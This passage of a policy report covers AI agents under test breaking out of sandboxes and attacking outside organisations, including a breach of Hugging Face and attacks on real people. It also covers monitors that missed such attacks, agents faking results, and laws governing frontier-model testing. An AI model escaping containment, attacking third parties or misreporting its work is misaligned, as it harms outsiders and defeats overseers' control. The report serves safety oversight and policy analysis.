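In OpenAI's case, Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the attack without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July.

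Anthropic's victims might never have found out if OpenAI had kept quiet. The two that Anthropic could reach quickly had noticed nothing. AISI was much faster. Its security team noticed unusual traffic, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert.

It is also hard to pass on a warning in time. AISI's agents began targeting real people on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure and a day after Anthropic identified what Mythos 5 had done. Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July. Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test, and a same-day alert to everyone testing the model might have stopped them.

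### What the testers changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. It also paused some training of models meant for release. In August, OpenAI said a significant number of training runs and tests were still on hold until it could move them to more secure environments, and that it would move safety research first.

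OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol while it trains or takes tests with tools. Before the incident, the monitors covered many training runs but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the responders let the run continue by default.

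Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. Reuters reports that internal tests paused only briefly, while external tests paused for several weeks and had resumed by 31 August. The company also paused its riskier reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of that training had restarted by the end of August, though Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says some high-risk training tasks would stay off until staff had reviewed them by hand. Outside testers must now meet security requirements before they can run unreleased models without the usual filters.

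AISI now requires testers to justify internet access, which they used to get by default, and is adding monitors that can block an action as it happens. Testing has resumed. In late September, AISI published a simulated test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software suppliers. AISI's update on 1 October described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

These pauses also had a drawback, because a developer that stops testing but continues training learns less about models that are becoming more capable. Anthropic and OpenAI avoided some of this problem by pausing training as well.

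### How much better containment can do

A properly closed connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, and tighter limits on internet access would probably have prevented AISI's. Both measures are possible with existing technology. OpenAI's case is harder because the company had meant to close its sandbox, but the agents found unknown flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will be enough.

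Monitoring can fail too. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, one new kind of monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Another, which blocks actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Testers therefore need several protections that don't all fail for the same reason. But they may spend too little on these protections, because much of the benefit goes to outside organisations such as Hugging Face.

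### Was the information worth the harm?

The incidents revealed behaviour that other tests had missed. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no sign of misalignment this severe. Once the company knew what to look for, it simulated the Mythos 5 incident. In this simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In Planned Obsolescence, another outside investigator calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one before something worse.

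Some of this behaviour would have appeared without capability tests. OpenAI's agents first built a message board during training in May, so a company that trained such models without testing them would still have had the problem, and might have noticed it later. But Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody tells them to carry out a cyberattack. If that is right, finding the behaviour early prevented less harm than the incidents suggest.

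A test that causes harm is still worth running if

chance of a later incident without it × damage of that incident × share that early discovery prevents

is greater than the harm done by the test. Suppose the test does 1 unit of harm. Without it, there is a 30% chance of a later incident that does 20 units, and early discovery would prevent half of that damage. The test then prevents 3 units of expected harm, for a net gain of 2.

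But testers can also run the same test in a sealed environment. If the sealed test does no harm, it is the better choice as long as it reveals more than two-thirds as much as the uncontained one. The numbers are invented, but they show why the incidents are a stronger argument for containing tests than for abandoning them.

It isn't clear how much a sealed test would reveal. Anthropic's simulation reproduced the behaviour without hurting anyone, but only after a real incident had shown what to simulate. Before that, the company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. In the reruns, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently in a real system.

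Quantifying the comparison would require counts of harmful runs and of all runs, with severity rated on a common scale. Researchers would also need to run the same models in sealed tests and monitor them in ordinary use, to see how often the harmful behaviour appears in each. The existing figures are too different to combine. Anthropic's first review, which covered many kinds of test, found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12, but on a single hard challenge with internet access deliberately switched on.

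Better investigations would also help. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had six days at OpenAI to study the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks to study its four incidents.

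## Which laws make a finding binding, and do penalties discourage testing?

Among the main laws on frontier models, only the European Union's AI Act lets an authority order a developer to restrict a model because of what a test showed. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, but let them decide what to commit to. Stronger laws could discourage testing, because a developer that has to restrict a model after finding a dangerous capability has a reason not to look for it.

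### The European Union can order a restriction

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test such a model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

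The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. If its evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores such a demand, refuses access or supplies misleading information faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

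This is enforced containment, but officials choose whether to act on a finding. The powers also cover only models on the European market, so a developer could keep a model out of Europe and release it elsewhere.

### California makes developers follow their own policies

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how they set and test capability thresholds, apply safeguards, and decide whether to release a model or use it widely inside the company. With each new model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. They must also send the state's Office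 of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

The law doesn't prescribe a particular test, threshold or safeguard, and a finding doesn't count as one of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report within 15 days. Most of these incidents involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a similar incident would count only if it involved such deception. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model can therefore wait to disclose it until the release or its next summary on internal use.

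Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For any company large enough to face it, that is less than a day's revenue. The act gives the attorney general no power to order a model off the market.

Lawmakers had considered a stricter version with an annual independent audit from 2030, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the final law lacks this audit. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the bill as a "light-touch approach", narrower than the predecessor the governor had vetoed.

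### New York retreated from a ban

New York's RAISE Act originally went further, imposing a duty to contain regardless of the developer's own policy. Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026) reports that the version signed in December 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 the state repealed and replaced the whole article. The stated aim in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is "to create more transparency". The replacement closely follows California's law, which has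 no such ban, so New York seems to have dropped its own.

The changes also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act omits outside audits and whistleblower protections.

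New York has one advantage over California because its Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and so may be able to tighten the requirements without a new act. According to the law firm Davis Polk, an office in the department will share enforcement with the attorney general. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two laws, but from 2028 it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the most significant difference among the three states' laws.

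Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer or accept payment that depends on the result. The audit covers whether the developer complied with the act, which includes following the developer's own framework. It does not have to establish whether the models are safe, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework. The developer then publishes the report with redactions, and the act entitles the attorney general only to a redacted copy.

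The act also has a filing requirement. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois until it has filed a statement with its addresses, owners and contact details, and paid a fee. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day.

| Law | Testing | Disclosure | Restriction after a finding | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
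| EU AI Act | Required | Serious incidents, and documents on request | Developer must reduce systemic risks; Commission can order restriction or withdrawal | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | As the developer's framework provides | Framework, results and incidents | As the framework provides | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
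| New York RAISE Act | Apparently as in California | Framework, reports and incidents | Apparently as in California | Financial Services office and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | As the framework provides, with a yearly compliance audit | Framework, results, incidents and audit report | As the framework provides | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |

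Only the Californian and European rules have had much chance to be enforced by the end of 2026, because New York's law starts in 2027 and Illinois's framework duty starts in 2028.

### Following a policy is not the same as containing a danger

A law that requires developers to follow their own policies binds them only to what those policies commit them to. If a developer promises to halt development at some threshold, California can penalise it for continuing. If it promises only to "strongly consider" halting, it can still continue after considering it. Anthropic's current policy doesn't commit it to a delay when a model could help someone build a biological weapon, so a law of this kind would not require one.

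Developers can also change their frameworks. In California and Illinois, they have 30 days to publish a material change and their reasons for it. A developer with an unwelcome test result could apparently weaken its framework, release the model and explain the change afterwards. Having to explain it publicly deters this somewhat, but penalties for breaking commitments also give developers a reason to make those commitments vaguer.

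These laws still improve on voluntary policies, because a developer can no longer quietly ignore a promise that remains in its framework. They also prohibit misstating a catastrophic risk. OpenAI has endorsed the states' approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. That may be because the approach requires little of large developers beyond what the more careful ones already do.

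### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Suppose a law required developers to restrict any model that a test showed to be dangerous, but left the testing to them. In the earlier example, one model in five is dangerous. Open release brings the developer 30 and restricted release brings 5. Openly releasing a dangerous model causes 100 in harm, and the developer bears a tenth of it.

| Developer's test | Developer's expected payoff | Expected harm to everyone |
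|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 20 |
| Misses three dangerous models in four | 27.25 | 15 |
| Misses one in five | 25.6 | 4 |
| Misses none | 25 | 0 |

The developer earns less as the test improves. A perfect test reduces its earnings by 3, even if the test is free to run. To make good testing worthwhile, the expected penalty for skipping or weakening it must exceed 3. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine must exceed 30, the developer's entire gain from releasing a safe model openly.

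This rule discourages testing by developers that would have ignored a dangerous finding or chosen milder safeguards than the law demands. A developer that would have restricted a dangerous model anyway loses nothing under the rule. If a developer would have ignored the finding, its test could have helped only outsiders, such as defenders and customers. More is lost when a developer that would have chosen milder safeguards doesn't test, because its test would have led to some protection. Many developers may be in this last group, since in most of the known cases developers released the model with extra safeguards.

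Liability can also discourage testing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would protect developers from liability for critical harms if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that found a dangerous capability and released the model anyway would look reckless. One that never ran the test could say it didn't know about the capability, though that defense would fail if a court decided that not testing was reckless.

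Developers also have other reasons to neglect testing, since Epoch AI's review found little sign of biological tests at several of them before any of these state laws took effect.

### The contact-tracing model

In 2020, British policymakers wanted to know whether a legal duty to self-isolate would reduce the spread of Covid-19. *Engagement and adherence trade-offs for SARS-CoV-2 contact tracing* (Lucas, Davis and colleagues, 2021) examined whether penalties would make more people isolate but fewer come forward.

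Each simulation starts with 20 infected people. Half of all infected people develop symptoms and would infect 1.3 others on average, while the rest would infect 0.65. Most infect nobody, and a few infect many. People with symptoms may report themselves by getting a test, which detects 65% of infections. Contact tracers then look for the people they infected and ask them to isolate. Anyone who isolates infects nobody during that time. An outbreak counts as large if it passes 2,000 cases or is still going after 300 days.

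Lucas and colleagues had no data on how much reporting would fall, so they tried many combinations and ran 15,000 simulations of each. These are some of the results when tracers reach 60% of the people who caught the virus from a known case:

| Share who report symptoms | Share who isolate | Reporting × isolation | Risk of a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 0.07 | 6% |
| 10% | 30% | 0.03 | 7% |
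| 10% | 70% | 0.07 | 6% |
| 30% | 30% | 0.09 | 5% |
| 50% | 70% | 0.35 | 1.5% |

If the first row is the situation before penalties, then penalties that raise isolation to 70% but cut reporting to 10% leave the risk unchanged. If isolation rises to only 30% with the same drop in reporting, the risk goes up slightly. But if isolation rises to 70% and reporting falls only to 50%, the risk drops by three-quarters.

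Penalties do worse if their main effect is to make people isolate for longer. In another set of simulations, 70% of people isolate, for one to 14 days, and the risk is 1% with 70% reporting. If everyone who isolates has to complete all 14 days, the risk stays at 1% when reporting falls to 50%, but rises to 6% when reporting falls to 10%.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that governments should avoid policies that increase isolation at the expense of reporting. Their figures support this only when reporting falls a long way or when the only gain is that people isolate for longer. The range of outcomes is also narrow because they assume that social distancing continues. Half of cases infect 1.3 people and half infect 0.65, an average of 0.975, so the epidemic would tend to shrink even without tracing.

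The central assumption, that penalties reduce reporting, is untested. Britain introduced fines on 28 September 2020, but so many other restrictions changed at the time that Lucas and colleagues doubted anyone could isolate the fines' effect. A survey from before the fines found that only 12% of people with symptoms had asked for a test, so reporting could not have fallen much further.

### How much testing could a law afford to lose?

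The third column of the table works like the product rule for AI. In the earlier illustration, testers detect 80% of dangerous capabilities, but only half of findings lead to restriction, so testing averts 28% of the harm. If a law made every finding lead to restriction, the public would be worse off only if detection fell below 40%. Testing would avert 42% of the harm at 60% detection, but only 21% at 30% detection.

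Lucas and colleagues also considered people who test themselves carelessly because they fear a positive result. Even when the test's detection rate fell from 65% to 35%, raising isolation from 10% to 70% halved the risk of a large outbreak, from 6% to 3%. AI tests can lose far more of their power, as the gap between two teams' results with GPT-4 Turbo showed. A developer that wanted a clean result could put less effort into elicitation, without falsifying anything.

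Governments can require a few large AI companies to undergo testing much more easily than they can find every person with a cough.

### Restricting models until they pass

One solution is to treat an untested model as if it had failed. In the worked example, a developer that skips the test would then get 5 instead of 28. With a perfect test, it would still get 25, so it would gain 20 by testing.

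During Slovakia's mass testing, anyone without a negative result had to quarantine. The campaign is good evidence that such a rule gets people tested, but medical staff took the swabs, so nobody could weaken the test.

A developer that runs its own test can weaken it, and the rule still leaves it a reason to do so. The developer would still earn 27.25 with a test that misses three out of four dangerous models. Barnett and Thiergart therefore want developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, such as the assumption that testers drew out the model's full ability, and to have outside experts review the justifications. Development would stop if a test revealed unacceptable danger or if the developer couldn't justify its assumptions.

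Restricting every model by default would be very disruptive today. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify their assumptions about misuse by people, because testers can study what attackers know and give themselves better access to the model than attackers have. For AI systems that act on their own, they see no current way to show that testers have found every route to harm or the limit of a system's abilities. A strict regulator would therefore have to halt much of the most advanced work until the science improved. Supporters might welcome this, but each false alarm in the worked example counts as a loss of 25, and a default restriction initially incurs that loss for every safe model.

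A narrower rule could require a specific test before a developer releases a model or uses it more widely internally, and set a deadline for the testers. It would cover fewer risks but would not require proof that the model is safe in every respect.

### Who should run the tests?

Compulsory testing stops developers from skipping tests, and outside testers make it harder for them to run poor ones. Outside testers sometimes elicit far more capability from a model than its developer does, as one team did with Claude Sonnet, but that doesn't show that every outside tester will.

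An auditor's independence depends partly on who chooses it. Illinois bans payments tied to the audit's result, but the developer still selects the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. An auditor that wants to be rehired therefore has a reason to be lenient.

Government licensing could reduce this problem. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft from two members of Congress under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. A new Virginia law orders a study of the same idea. In California, an early version of SB 813 in 2025 proposed that private bodies certify models and that developers of certified models get a defence in some lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors. A legal defence gives developers a reason to seek certification, but they would look for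 the most lenient certifier unless the state policed all certifiers.

The European Commission's power to appoint its own experts avoids this, because developers don't choose the experts and can't refuse them. It also gives developers a reason to test properly beforehand, since they would be embarrassed if the experts found something a poor test had missed.

### Penalties for hiding, protection for telling

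Developers will avoid findings if a law penalises the finding itself, but if it penalises concealment instead, a developer that has already found something is better off reporting it. California and Illinois both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception is fair, but without compulsory tests it may protect a developer that never tested for dangerous capabilities. California's ban covers every frontier developer, but its penalty applies only to large ones.

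Concealment is hard to detect from outside, so these laws rely on employees to report it. California and Illinois bar frontier developers from retaliating against employees who tell the authorities or certain managers about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors every quarter. California's law already requires this channel, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists it among Illinois's improvements on that law.

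The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices that a test was rigged would have to rely on general whistleblower law. The definition doesn't mention outside testers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that a protected employee in California can sue over retaliation. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

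The laws do less to encourage companies to report their own findings. California and Illinois keep incident reports out of public records, which makes reporting less risky, but neither state's law promises a smaller penalty to a developer that reports itself. Lucas and colleagues suggest reassuring people that reporting has no legal consequences, and paying those who lose income by isolating. For AI, a regulator could waive penalties for past lapses that a developer discloses promptly, while keeping the duty to restrict the model. It couldn't easily compensate a company for withholding a leading product, because the lost revenue could reach billions of dollars.

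### What enforcement would demand of the state

A regulator needs few specialists if it relies on developers' reports, but to check them it needs people who can get a model to perform at its best. Such people are scarce, and outside testers already complain of having only days with each model. In California the reports go to an emergency-services office, and in Illinois to the emergency-management agency. Either agency may hire experts, but neither state's law requires it to test models. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of oversight, so taxpayers need not fund all of it.

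More thorough testing also takes longer. If every model had to wait for a trial as slow as the laboratory study with novices, the delay could do more harm than the trial prevented. A regulator could instead require models to pass quick tests before release and use slow trials for occasional checks, as METR suggests for developers.

All three states also limit their laws' main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to spare smaller companies the expense. But as Toner argues, matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time, so developers below the revenue or computing limits will eventually be able to build models as dangerous as the ones these laws now cover. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53 and told the Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions.
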